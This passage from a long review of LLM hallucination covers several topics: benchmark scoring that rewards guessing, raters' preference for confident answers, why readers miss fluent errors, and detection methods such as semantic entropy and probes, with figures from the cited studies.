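| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

A developer who looks only at accuracy would reject the check for all four models, although it removes many errors. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score at every penalty above zero. At zero penalty, the researchers used a different check that picks the better of the two answers, and it raised each model's score by only one or two points per hundred questions.

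The experiment shows which methods a revised scoreboard would favour, but not whether developers who adopted it would end up with more honest models, since nobody trained a model on it. The argument also depends on benchmark scores strongly influencing what developers build and release. They probably have some influence, but GPT-5-mini is evidence that a developer will sometimes accept lower accuracy for fewer errors. Kalai and colleagues themselves note that hallucination rates have fallen substantially even though most benchmarks still reward guessing.

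They also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold, so a model that behaves well when told the penalty for a wrong answer may not do so in ordinary use. They acknowledge that classifying answers as right, wrong or declined works better for a birthday than for a biography, which can be partly right and include hedged claims.

Tests of long answers can also reward guessing. F1@K, the score from the previous section that combines precision with coverage, gives an answer with *S* supported claims out of *N* a score of 2*S*/(*N* + *K*), provided *S* is no more than *K*. Adding a claim raises the expected score if its chance of being supported is above *S*/(*N* + *K*), half the current score. The Curie answer had five supported claims out of six, with *K* at 10, so adding any claim with more than a 31% chance of being supported would raise its expected score. If the test measured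 only precision, the added claim would need a chance above 83%.

### What raters prefer

Human raters influence a model more directly than benchmarks do, since benchmarks mostly act through developers' choices. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a second model, called the reward model, to predict the raters' preferences. The developer then adjusts the language model to earn higher predicted ratings. Direct preference optimisation, a related method, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

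*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) cites earlier research in which raters often preferred confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. A model trained on these ratings can earn a higher reward by sounding sure, even if it is no more accurate. This is plausible, since a rater who has no time to look up a birthday can judge only the wording. The same training may also make wrong answers harder to spot, as discussed in the next section with the evidence on readers.

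AI graders can have a similar bias. In WildBench, the exception among the ten benchmarks, a language model marks answers to real users' questions out of ten. Under its instructions, an answer that doesn't help the user solve the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair answer with problems such as factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6. "I don't know" could therefore score below a complete answer that contains invented facts. Kalai and colleagues add that AI graders sometimes accept long, incorrect answers even in mathematics.

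The best-known evidence on calibration comes from GPT-4, released in 2023. OpenAI compared the probabilities that the model assigned to multiple-choice options with how often those options were right. The two matched closely before reinforcement learning and less well afterwards. But the comparison covers everything OpenAI did in that stage of training, so it can't isolate the effect of raters preferring confident answers. Probabilities on multiple-choice options are also only indirect evidence about the tone of a paragraph.

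Losing calibration isn't always a fault. A pretrained model that matches its training text will state birthdays about as often as the text does, including birthdays it never learned. Training it to decline when it doesn't know a birthday makes it a better source of information, even though it then matches the text less closely. Preference training has also reduced some errors, such as common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Preference training may well teach models to sound surer than they should, but the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that accuracy scores favour guessing.

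### Writing on from a false detail

A model generates each word to fit the words before it, including any mistakes. If a biography opens by calling an engineer an architect, the next sentence is more likely to be about buildings than engines. Fan, Duan and Xu (2026) observe in *IUQ* that long answers to the same question may differ from one another but seldom contradict themselves. They set out to measure how often a model writes something that fits the rest of an answer but conflicts with its answers elsewhere.

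The procedure works by taking each claim out of its story. The model writes five answers to a question and splits each one into claims. For every claim it then writes up to three short questions, such as "What is Rory Byrne's profession?", and answers each several times in a separate session, without seeing the long answer. Finally the model estimates what percentage of the short answers' content conflicts with the claim or with anything before it in the long answer. If *X*(*q*) is that estimate for question *q*, as a fraction, and a claim *c* has *n* questions, the claim's faithfulness is

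*F*(*c*) = 1 − (1/*n*) Σ *X*(*q*).

A score of 1 means the model's short answers never conflicted with what it had written. Faithfulness here means consistency with the model's own separate answers, so a false claim can still score 1. The topics were 50 people from the FActScore biographies and 50 well-documented subjects from LongFact. For GPT-4o alone, these produced 9,035 claims and more than 61,000 short answers.

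| Questions | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 | Qwen2 | Gemma 3 | Mistral Small |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biographies (FActScore) | 0.927 | 0.816 | 0.700 | 0.697 | 0.679 |
| Well-known topics (LongFact) | 0.974 | 0.959 | 0.954 | 0.919 | 0.911 |

All five models were less consistent on the biographies, many of which concern little-known people. Scores also varied more from claim to claim within a biography, so the same text contained both steady and unsteady claims. These are older or smaller models, so the figures may not apply to the leading models of 2026.

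Rory Byrne is an engineer and car designer. Llama 3.3 described him as an Irish architect, born in Dublin in 1950, who founded a firm called Baxter Byrne Associates, worked on the "Arkangel Tower" and won two named awards. All eleven claims in the biography were false. Comparing the five versions would have given little sign that his profession was wrong, because three of them agreed that he was an architect. When asked about his profession separately, the model answered "architect" once and "civil engineer" twice. These answers were also wrong, but they became unstable without the rest of the biography.

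The example also shows a weakness in the measurement. The model rated its own reply "architect" as 50% in conflict with the claim that Byrne was an architect, although the two agree. Counting that reply as no conflict would raise the claim's faithfulness from 0.17 to 0.33. Fan, Duan and Xu acknowledge that the model can hallucinate while checking itself and that the procedure may not catch it. The measure also misses some invented claims. One of the false awards scored 0.72 because the model's separate answers named other architecture prizes, which don't contradict the claim since a person can win several.

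To test whether earlier text matters, the researchers repeated the analysis, comparing each claim only with the claims that came after it. If models invent details to fit what they have already written, conflicts with earlier claims should predict errors better than conflicts with later ones. Conflicts with earlier claims were the better predictor in 11 of 12 comparisons, although most of the differences were small. This supports the explanation indirectly, since the researchers didn't insert a false detail and watch what followed.

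Zhao and colleagues did insert false details and found almost no effect on later sentences, but a wrong birth date is a milder test than a wrong profession. Both results could be right if only some mistakes spread. Low faithfulness on obscure people could also occur without errors spreading, because the model has learned little about them and makes a new guess each time.

### Blanks that a biography has to fill

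Some details appear in an answer because the format calls for them, such as dates and places in a biography or figures in a research summary. A model that has learned the format will tend to produce a date after "was born on", even if it hasn't learned the right one. Adding more admissions of ignorance to the training text wouldn't solve the problem, since Kalai and colleagues prove their lower bound for text that may already contain many.

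The 2025 paper reports the answers three chatbots gave when asked for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. None gave the correct title, and all three added a year (2002, 2005 and 2007) that the question hadn't asked for. The correct year is 2001. Two also named the wrong university, Harvard in one case and MIT in the other, instead of Carnegie Mellon. A reference to a dissertation normally contains a title, a university and a year.

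A model can often use vaguer wording. OpenAI's researchers contrast "September 30" with "Sometime in autumn", which is less specific and more likely to be right. Historians write "c. 1950" when the record is incomplete, but readers will assume that is what it means, and a biography has no accepted way to show that its author is guessing. Stating a probability would be honest but would sound odd, as in the researchers' example of a model that says it is "1/365 certain" of a birthday.

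These examples show the pattern but not how much the format contributes to it. A fair test would be to have a model give the same facts in a biography, a list and answers to separate questions, then compare how often it guessed in each.

### The doubt a model has and the doubt it expresses

There is good evidence that a model has some information about which of its claims are shaky, even when it states them all in the same tone. Internal doubt means anything in the model's probabilities, internal activity or repeated answers that predicts whether a claim is wrong. Expressed doubt is what the reader sees, such as a hedge or a refusal. The model had plenty of internal doubt about the Byrne biography but expressed none of it. A later section covers the methods for extracting internal doubt.

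GPT-5-mini's results on SimpleQA show that the doubt can be useful. When the researchers told the model that only correct answers would earn credit, its refusals fell from 63.2% to 1.5% and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%. It answered about 62 more questions per hundred but got only about six more right, a success rate of roughly 9%. (This figure is approximate because the instruction may also have changed some of its other answers.) Without the instruction, it was right on about 43% of the questions it answered. The model had mostly declined questions it would probably have got wrong, although it was still wrong on more than half of those it chose to answer.

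Models can also adjust when they are told the penalty for an error. Stating the one-point penalty raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22, and in all but one case the four models declined more often as the stated threshold rose. But they still didn't decline often enough. With penalties of three or nine points, all four scored below zero without the consistency check, which is worse than if they had declined every question.

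The confidence that models state as a number has been less reliable. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, also measures the gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues report calibration errors above 70% for most of the models on its leaderboard, at a time when every model got fewer than 30% of the questions right. They caution that calibration error doesn't measure hallucination. A model that was always wrong and always stated 0% confidence would be perfectly calibrated.

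OpenAI's Model Spec favours admitting uncertainty, and its December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, call this ranking vague. It doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is, so any penalty above zero satisfies it, and the confidence required to answer could be almost anywhere between 0 and 100%.

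OpenAI's o4-mini got 76.8% of its answers wrong and declined 2.6%, which is hard to reconcile with any threshold but the lowest. For the four larger models, subtracting the penalised scores from the accuracy scores gives approximate error and refusal rates when the questions included no information about marking.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 1% |
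| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 7% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 33% |

On SimpleQA, GPT-5 gave about six wrong answers for every question it declined, while Claude Opus 4.5 declined about as often as it answered wrongly. The researchers used default settings and warn against reading the experiment as a controlled comparison of models. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models. SimpleQA asks for one fact at a time, so a model can only answer or decline. In a biography, it can also leave out a doubtful date without comment or put "probably" before it, and these figures don't show how often it does either.

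## Why readers miss errors in fluent text

A reader who had never heard of Rory Byrne would have found little wrong with Llama 3.3's biography of him, because its invented details all suited the Irish architect it described. Without outside knowledge, a reader has to judge such a text by how it reads, mainly by its tone, coherence, level of detail and layout.

### Why the usual cues fail

These cues work fairly well on human authors. People who don't know a subject often hesitate, stay vague or contradict themselves, and compiling a list of references takes effort. The value of a cue depends on how much more often it accompanies true claims than false ones:

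odds after the cue = odds before the cue × P(cue | true) / P(cue | false).

Suppose nine in ten claims on some subject are true, which is odds of 9 to 1. If an author sounds confident about 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones, a confident tone raises the odds to 36 to 1. If a chatbot sounds confident about 95% of both, the odds stay at 9 to 1 and its tone tells the reader nothing. (These percentages are invented.)

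Chatbot answers are often closer to the second case. An exact date suggests that a human author looked it up, but DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong birthdays for Kalai that were just as exact, without hedging. Coherence is a weak test too, because an invented account of someone's career can be consistent throughout. A model can also easily produce headings, numbered steps and references, whether or not the content is right.

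The cues would regain some value if a model hedged mainly on the claims it gets wrong. A contradiction is still good evidence of an error, since two different birth dates for the same person can't both be right, but long answers rarely contradict themselves.

Psychologists have described two tendencies that can make errors harder to notice. People tend to judge a statement more likely to be true when it is easy to take in, a quality called processing fluency. They also tend to believe what they read or hear unless something prompts doubt, which is called truth bias. Daniel Gilbert argued in 1991 that people accept an idea as they understand it and reject it only in a further step, which a tired or hurried reader may never take. In 1984, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo reported that people with little stake in an issue were swayed more by the number of arguments than by their quality. This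 research predates chatbots. It makes it plausible that readers miss fluent errors, but measuring how often they do requires experiments with model-written text.

### The gap between a model's confidence and a reader's

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared readers' confidence in a model's answers with the model's own confidence. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2025. The researchers showed 301 people in the United States 40 questions each, with a model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions ranging from school to professional level, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions.

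For the multiple-choice questions, a model's confidence was the probability it gave to its chosen option. For the trivia questions, the researchers asked the model whether its answer was true and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants did not see these probabilities. The researchers picked questions from across the range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time.

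The first measure was calibration error. It sorts the estimates into *M* bands of confidence, compares average confidence with actual accuracy in each band, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more estimates:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ/*N*) × |confidenceₘ − accuracyₘ|,

where *n*ₘ is the number of estimates in band *m* and *N* is the total. If readers average 80% confidence in answers that are right half the time, that band has a gap of 30 percentage points. For GPT-3.5, the readers' error was about 0.29, or 29 points on average. The models' own confidence was much better calibrated. On the multiple-choice questions, the readers' error came mainly from trusting the answers too much.

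The second measure was discrimination, which is how well readers can tell right answers from wrong ones, regardless of whether they are too trusting overall. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Model and questions | Model's own confidence | Readers' confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
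| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing. The models' probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful, but the explanations conveyed very little of it to readers. Steyvers called this "a disconnect between what LLMs know and what people think they know" in an announcement from his university (UC Irvine, 2025).

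A second set of experiments, with 179 of the participants, varied the stated confidence and length of the explanations. Some began with "I am not sure", some with "I am somewhat sure" and some with "I am sure". Each was a bare statement of about nine words, a short explanation with a median of 24 to 34 words, or a long one with a median of 64 to 115, with both medians depending on the model. The wording strongly affected readers' trust, and the longer the explanation, the more they trusted it. But the extra length did not make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Discrimination was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the bare statements, and the statistical test favoured no difference.

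Steyvers and his co-authors then estimated what would happen if the wording matched the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings where it happened to match, such as those of doubtful explanations for low-confidence answers, and both gaps narrowed. Nobody used a chatbot that worked this way. Matching the wording also didn't help participants get more questions right. They chose the model's answer to the multiple-choice questions 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer was doubtful would therefore have been of limited use to them, since they often couldn't find a better one.

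These are older models, and each explanation supported one short answer. Steyvers and colleagues leave open whether the results extend to longer, open-ended questions. A long report could be worse for readers, since length alone raised their confidence, but it also gives them more chances to notice something they know is wrong.

### Length and the appearance of effort

In those experiments, readers couldn't have found most of the errors without knowing the subject. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, used errors that a careful reader could find from the text alone. They gave 24 professionals 15 items from a modified critical-thinking test, each with a GPT-5 explanation of 42 to 150 words. In seven of the items, they left the reasoning intact but planted a wrong conclusion that didn't follow from it.

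Participants judged correct conclusions accurately an estimated 71% to 81% of the time, depending on the length of the explanation. Their accuracy on wrong conclusions was 25% with short explanations, 54% with medium ones and 31% with long ones. Most people in the short and long groups accepted a conclusion that the text above it didn't support.

The advantage of medium length is much less certain than the difference between right and wrong conclusions. There were only two or three wrong items at each length, and the researchers sorted existing explanations by word count instead of writing each one at three lengths, so the medium items may have had easier errors. The uncertainty ranges are also wide, at 36% to 71% for medium explanations and 17% to 49% for long ones.

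*Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025) studied longer answers, many with references. The six participants were members of the research team at the University of Aveiro in Portugal. One collected the answers and removed the chatbots' names, three evaluated the answers, and two did the same evaluation before analysing the others' comments. The results cover ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Le Chat, although a table in the paper lists Claude and Copilot in place of the last two. The questions were, in order, ten about real events, seven about everyday problems, and six meant to mislead, some of them about things that don't exist.

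The evaluators tended to treat length and the number of references as signs of quality. One marked down a clear and complete answer because "the response is too brief". On a question about bus passengers' rights, Gemini wrote 1,551 words with many references. The analysts thought the length and references gave an illusion of validity, which the evaluators didn't always point out. The evaluators had no consistent way of checking references. They sometimes gave good scores to answers whose sources were poor or inaccessible, and sometimes marked down correct answers with credible sources.

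One of the misleading questions was about changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education that doesn't exist. Le Chat replied that UNESCO had adopted the charter in May 2025 and listed the changes. Gemini correctly said that the charter didn't exist but still listed changes, drawing on other UNESCO documents. None of the evaluators reported that Gemini's list was speculation. The correct opening sentence probably made the rest look more careful than it was. In another case, Gemini described an AI and democracy summit in Brussels that never took place, and supported the account with credible sources on related topics.

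The evaluators were academics who knew the purpose of the experiment, so a failure to consider that the answers might be wrong can't explain much of why errors were missed. Fatigue might, since both evaluators and analysts reported an overwhelming workload. The study was small and interpretive, and a mistake in preparing the materials kept the team from assessing citations in the first round. Errors were missed in fluent, well-referenced answers, but the study didn't compare plain and polished versions of the same false claim, so it can't show how many would have been missed in badly written answers.

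### Error verifiability

An explanation can convince readers without helping them find mistakes. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) proposes measuring this help separately, as "error verifiability", the degree to which an explanation lets a reader judge correctly whether the answer is right.

The measurement uses two judgements of each answer. A baseline judge sees only the question and the answer. A second judge, called the rater here, also sees the explanation. The answer is either right or wrong, and the baseline judge is either correct or mistaken about it, which makes four groups. Let *c* be 1 when the rater judges an answer correctly and 0 otherwise. The balanced score, written *v*_bal, is the mean of the average *c* in each group:

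*v*_bal = ¼ (*v*_missed errors + *v*_caught errors + *v*_doubted right answers + *v*_accepted right answers).

The baseline judge either "missed" or "caught" each wrong answer, and either "doubted" or "accepted" each right one. Missed errors are the hardest test, because the explanation has to reveal a mistake that the answer alone did not.

A test of whether readers catch errors should include equal numbers of right and wrong answers. Most answers from a good model are right, so without this balance a reader can score well by believing everything. If 90 out of 100 answers are right, a reader who accepts them all judges 90 correctly without reading any of them critically.

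| Group | Answers | Correct judgements, accepts everything | Correct judgements, critical reader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed errors | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| Caught errors | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Doubted right answers | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Accepted right answers | 80 | 80 | 72 |
| Plain accuracy | | 90% | 87% |
| Balanced score | | 0.50 | 0.80 |

The credulous reader scores slightly higher on plain accuracy, despite letting all ten errors through. That reader's balanced score is the average of 0, 0, 1 and 1, which is 0.5, no better than chance. The critical reader's is the average of 0.5, 1, 0.8 and 0.9, which is 0.8. The critical reader lets through only three errors but also rejects ten right answers. That trade would make sense for drug doses, but less so for picking a film to watch.

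Zhu and colleagues used language models (GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) as raters because they needed far more judgements than people could supply. To test whether the models could stand in for human readers, the researchers had 19 undergraduates judge answers to competition mathematics problems, eight with explanations and eight without. The students had passed a screening test and weren't allowed scratch paper or outside help. They were right 83.6% of the time from the answer alone and 80.9% with the explanation, a difference of about four judgements in total, so the explanations had little effect on their accuracy.

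Cohen's kappa for agreement between the models and the students was about 0.5, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. The paper calls this high, but "moderate" would be fairer. To reach this level for the baseline, the researchers also had to let the models reason briefly before judging. They did not give the raters this step, so the two judgements differ in more than the explanation.

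### Training, accuracy and errors that are harder to see

The previous section left open whether training on people's preferences makes wrong answers harder to spot. Zhu and her team tracked two small open models, Tulu 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B, through stages of training. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, Tulu's score for missed errors was 0.717 after training on example answers, fell to 0.602 after direct preference optimisation, and recovered to 0.656 in the final version.

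That is the clearest drop among eight comparisons, covering two models and four sets of questions. Between those two stages, the score for missed errors fell in six of the eight, while the score for caught errors fell and the score for doubted right answers rose in all eight. The raters had become more willing to believe the answers, whether right or wrong. This improved the balanced score in six of the eight comparisons, so the average can hide the change that matters most to someone worried about unmarked errors.

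The researchers suggest that preference training improved the style of every answer, which removed clues that some were wrong. But both models also became more accurate in this stage, and they may have stopped making the obvious mistakes first, leaving errors that would be harder to catch in any style. Telling these explanations apart would require rewriting the same mistake in the style of each training stage, and nobody did this.

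Comparing different models shows a similar pattern. The table shows results on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, ordered from the least to the most accurate model.

| Model | Accuracy | Balanced score | Missed errors | Doubted right answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.56 | 0.65 | 0.48 | 0.41 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.58 |
| Tulu 3.1 8B | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
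| Qwen3 8B | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.43 | 0.64 |
| Grok 4 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.90 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.77 | 0.59 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.05 | 0.93 |

With OLMo's explanations, raters recognised about half of the errors that the baseline judge had missed, compared with one in twenty with DeepSeek-V3's. DeepSeek-V3's errors were harder to see, but it also made fewer of them, so a reader could still come away with fewer false beliefs from it than from OLMo.

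The trend has exceptions. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest balanced score of the seven models on MATH500, a set of competition problems, while getting 90% of them right. Some of the lowest scores in mathematics are also based on very few wrong answers. Only 200 questions came from each benchmark, so DeepSeek-V3, with 98.5% accuracy on MATH500, got about three wrong. MMLU is better evidence because every model got dozens of questions wrong.

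The raters were small models that probably knew less than DeepSeek-V3 or Grok 4. A rater that would have made the same mistake is unlikely to object to it. The scores are therefore a limited measure of the explanations themselves, but the raters were in a similar position to an ordinary person asking a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject.

### Rewriting an answer to expose its errors

Rewriting a fluent explanation in plainer language may not make its mistakes easier to find. Zhu and colleagues rewrote explanations as numbered steps, in a precise professional style, and in a shorter, simpler form, keeping the answer the same each time. On GSM8K, all three styles lowered the balanced score for all three models tested, by up to 0.08. On the other question sets, the effects were small or inconsistent. Numbered steps may make an argument easier to follow, but the reader still needs the fact that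 would contradict it.

The rewrites that worked added information missing from the original explanation. For mathematics, a model compared the answer with other answers to the same question and rewrote the explanation to point out possible mistakes where they disagreed. This raised the balanced score by 0.02 to 0.08 in every case. It didn't work reliably for factual questions, and it lowered Tulu's score by 0.07 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Repeating a calculation can expose a mistake, but a model that has learned a false fact may repeat it in every answer.

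For factual questions, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checked every claim in the explanation. The rewriting model then added a visible note beside each claim that was wrong or impossible to verify. The balanced score rose by 0.03 to 0.09. This result is encouraging for marking individual claims, but the method requires a checker better informed than the original model. The experiment also measured how raters reacted to the notes, and the raters were language models, which may give such notes more weight than a hurried person would.

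Adding hedges did very little. The researchers ranked each model's answers by confidence, using three measures, and rewrote the least confident ones to sound unsure. Hedging only those answers was usually no better than hedging every answer or none, and most gains were below 0.02. Steyvers and colleagues had found that matching the wording to the model's confidence helped readers tell right answers from wrong ones. They used people instead of models as raters, added short standard phrases, and chose questions that spread the models' confidence evenly, which makes confidence a more useful signal. Both results may be correct for their setting, but neither study used long answers.

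The same reservation applies to error verifiability as a whole. The questions were mathematics problems and multiple-choice tests, where each explanation supports one answer that can be checked against a key. A paragraph in a long report may support several claims, some true and some false, and a reader who correctly trusts most of them can still accept an important false one.

### Knowledgeable and suspicious readers

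Readers who know the facts can spot errors much more easily, as Illingworth could with his own paper. The students in the mathematics experiment probably did well without explanations because they could work out many of the problems themselves.

Feeling knowledgeable seems to help less. In the experiments with GPT-3.5, participants who expected to get more than half the questions on a topic right had a discrimination score of 0.600, against 0.579 for the rest, with no evidence of a real difference. But these participants were members of the public who typically expected to score between 30% and 45%, depending on the topic, so this isn't a fair test of expertise. The academics in Aveiro were experts in communication technology, but many of the questions were about other subjects, such as train times and health service rules. None of these studies gave specialists long answers in their own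 field, where they would have the best chance of catching errors.

A reader could also treat very precise details as a reason for doubt instead of trust. This makes some sense on obscure subjects, where ChatGPT's 2023 biographies were least accurate. On well-known subjects, most exact dates are right, so a reader who doubted them all would reject far more true claims than false ones. A precise claim such as "born on 24 July 1897" is also easier to look up than a vague one such as "born in the late nineteenth century".

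## How doubtful claims can be detected from the model's own signals

Software can look for doubtful claims using information the reader never sees, such as the probabilities a model gave to its words or the answers it gives when asked again. The methods in this section give each claim a confidence score without looking anything up, and flag the claim if its score is too low.

Researchers usually compare such methods by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the discrimination score from the previous section, applied to claims. It is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen false one. Suppose a method gives three true claims scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two false claims scores of 0.7 and 0.3. The true claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5,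 and a perfect method would give 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a method can have a high AUROC and still be badly calibrated.

### Token probabilities

The simplest signal is the probability that the model gave to each token as it wrote it. Multiplying these gives the probability of a whole passage, but that product shrinks with every extra token. Most methods therefore average the logarithms. For a passage of *N* tokens written in reply to a prompt *x*, the score is

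(1/*N*) Σ log *P*(*s*ᵢ | *s*₁ … *s*ᵢ₋₁, *x*),

where *s*ᵢ is the token at position *i*. Perplexity is a rescaled version of this average. Token-level entropy instead measures how widely the model spread its probability over all the possible next tokens. Both cost almost nothing, because the model has already computed the numbers, but some companies don't give outsiders access to them.

A low probability can mean doubt about the fact or only about how to phrase it. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris". Suppose a model gives these three answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25. Their entropy, −Σ *p* ln *p*, is 1.08, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three options, although the model has no doubt about which city is the capital. Averaging probabilities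 across a sentence can also hide doubt about a fact, for example when the model was unsure only about the last two digits of a year and the sentence contains twenty routine words.

### Repeated sampling

A model picks its tokens partly at random, so asking it the same question again usually produces different text. If it has learned a fact well, the fact should appear in most versions. Potsawee Manakul, Adian Liusie and Mark Gales used this idea in SelfCheckGPT (2023), which needs no access to the model's internals and no outside source.

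Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, describe a simple version for long answers. The software collects *m* more answers to the same prompt. A smaller model, trained to judge whether one text implies another, estimates the probability *p*ₑ that each extra answer implies the claim. The confidence score for claim *s* is the average:

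*c*(*s*) = (1/*m*) Σ *p*ₑ(*y*ⱼ, *s*),

where *y*ⱼ is one of the extra answers. Suppose a biography dates Marie Curie's chemistry prize to 1912, and the software samples five more. Two of them also give 1912 and get 0.95 each, two give 1911 and get 0, and one doesn't mention the year and gets 0.05. The score is 0.39.

This formula penalises omission almost as much as contradiction, so a true detail that the model seldom mentions can score low. Other versions count only contradictions, but Bouchard and colleagues found that the formula above worked better in all ten combinations of model and question set they tried. This suggests that details the model usually leaves out are more likely to be wrong.

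### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues wanted to measure doubt about meaning separately from doubt about wording. Their method asks the model a question several times and groups the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other in the context of the question, which a language model judges. If *P*(*c*|*x*) is the total probability of the answers in group *c*, the semantic entropy is

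SE(*x*) = −Σ *P*(*c*|*x*) log *P*(*c*|*x*).

If the model's probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can replace them, and this worked about as well in the tests.

Suppose a model answers the question about Curie's chemistry prize with "1911", "In 1911", "She won it in 1911", "1912" and "1910". The three groups have shares of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, so

SE = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95.

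Five answers with the same meaning would score 0, and five with five different meanings would score ln 5, or 1.61. A method that compared only the wording would give 1.61 here, because no two of the answers are worded identically.

Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 over 30 combinations of models and question sets, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on wording. The tests used older models, such as Llama 2, and one-sentence answers. Some false alarms came from the way the method grouped answers by meaning. When asked when BSkyB's digital service was launched, a model answered "1998" once and "1 October 1998" twice. The method treated these as different meanings and flagged a correct answer.

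Long answers need extra steps because the order of the facts can vary between versions. A regenerated sentence of a biography may describe the person's job where the original described their family, which doesn't indicate an error. Farquhar and colleagues therefore split the biography into claims and have a model write questions that each claim would answer. The original model answers each question three more times, and the researchers compute the entropy of those answers together with the original claim. On 150 hand-labelled claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 people, this method detected errors better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

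One weakness is that the entropy doesn't show whether the claim is in the majority or the minority. It is 0.56 if the biography gives 1912 and all three new answers give 1911, but also if the biography and two new answers give 1911 and the third gives 1912. Comparing the claim directly with the sampled answers, as in the previous method, would distinguish these cases.

### Asking the model for a score

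The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is in a claim, which anyone can do in a chat window. But the model generates its stated confidence as text, just as it generates a hedge, so the number may not match the probabilities it computed when generating the claim.

A variant called P(True) shows the model several of its own answers, asks whether the main one is "(a) True" or "(b) False", and uses the probability the model assigns to "a" as the confidence score. It averaged 0.698 in the tests by Farquhar and colleagues, well below semantic entropy, but it seemed to improve as models got larger.

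*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probabilities across more than 50 models. Token probabilities were significantly better calibrated and significantly better at ranking right outputs above wrong ones. However, every task accepted only one exact output, so uncertainty about phrasing had little effect on the probabilities. Token probabilities would probably have less of an advantage in ordinary prose, where the same claim can be worded in many ways.

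### Probes

As a model processes text, each of its layers represents every token as a long list of numbers, called a hidden state. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from these numbers. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained probes to estimate the chance that each token belongs to a false detail:

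*p*ᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*),

where **h**ᵢ is the hidden state of token *i*, training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The probe runs while the model is writing and adds very little computation, so an interface could mark a doubtful name as soon as it appears.

These probes look for false entities, such as names, dates and citations, instead of false claims. An entity has a definite position in the text, whereas a claim often can't be extracted until the sentence ends. To make training examples, the researchers had models write long answers, mostly to questions from LongFact and a larger set built on it. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web and labelled each entity as supported, not supported or lacking enough information. Entities with either of the last two labels counted as hallucinated. An entity's score is the highest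 score among its tokens, because in a phrase like "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

The table shows each method's AUROC on text by Llama 3.3 70B, and the share of false entities it caught in LongFact answers when it wrongly flagged 10% of supported entities. The LoRA probe also makes small trained adjustments to the language model.

| Method | Short trivia answers | LongFact answers | Long medical answers | LongFact errors caught |
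| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perplexity | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 30% |
| Semantic entropy | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 39% |
| Linear probe | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 65% |
| LoRA probe | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 72% |

All the methods did worse on long answers than on trivia, but the probes' scores fell less. The probes also did well on the medical questions, which were not in their training data. By contrast, Farquhar and colleagues had found that a classifier using hidden states became less accurate when the questions differed from those it was trained on. The variety of the training text may explain the difference. Probes that Obeso and colleagues trained only on short answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers.

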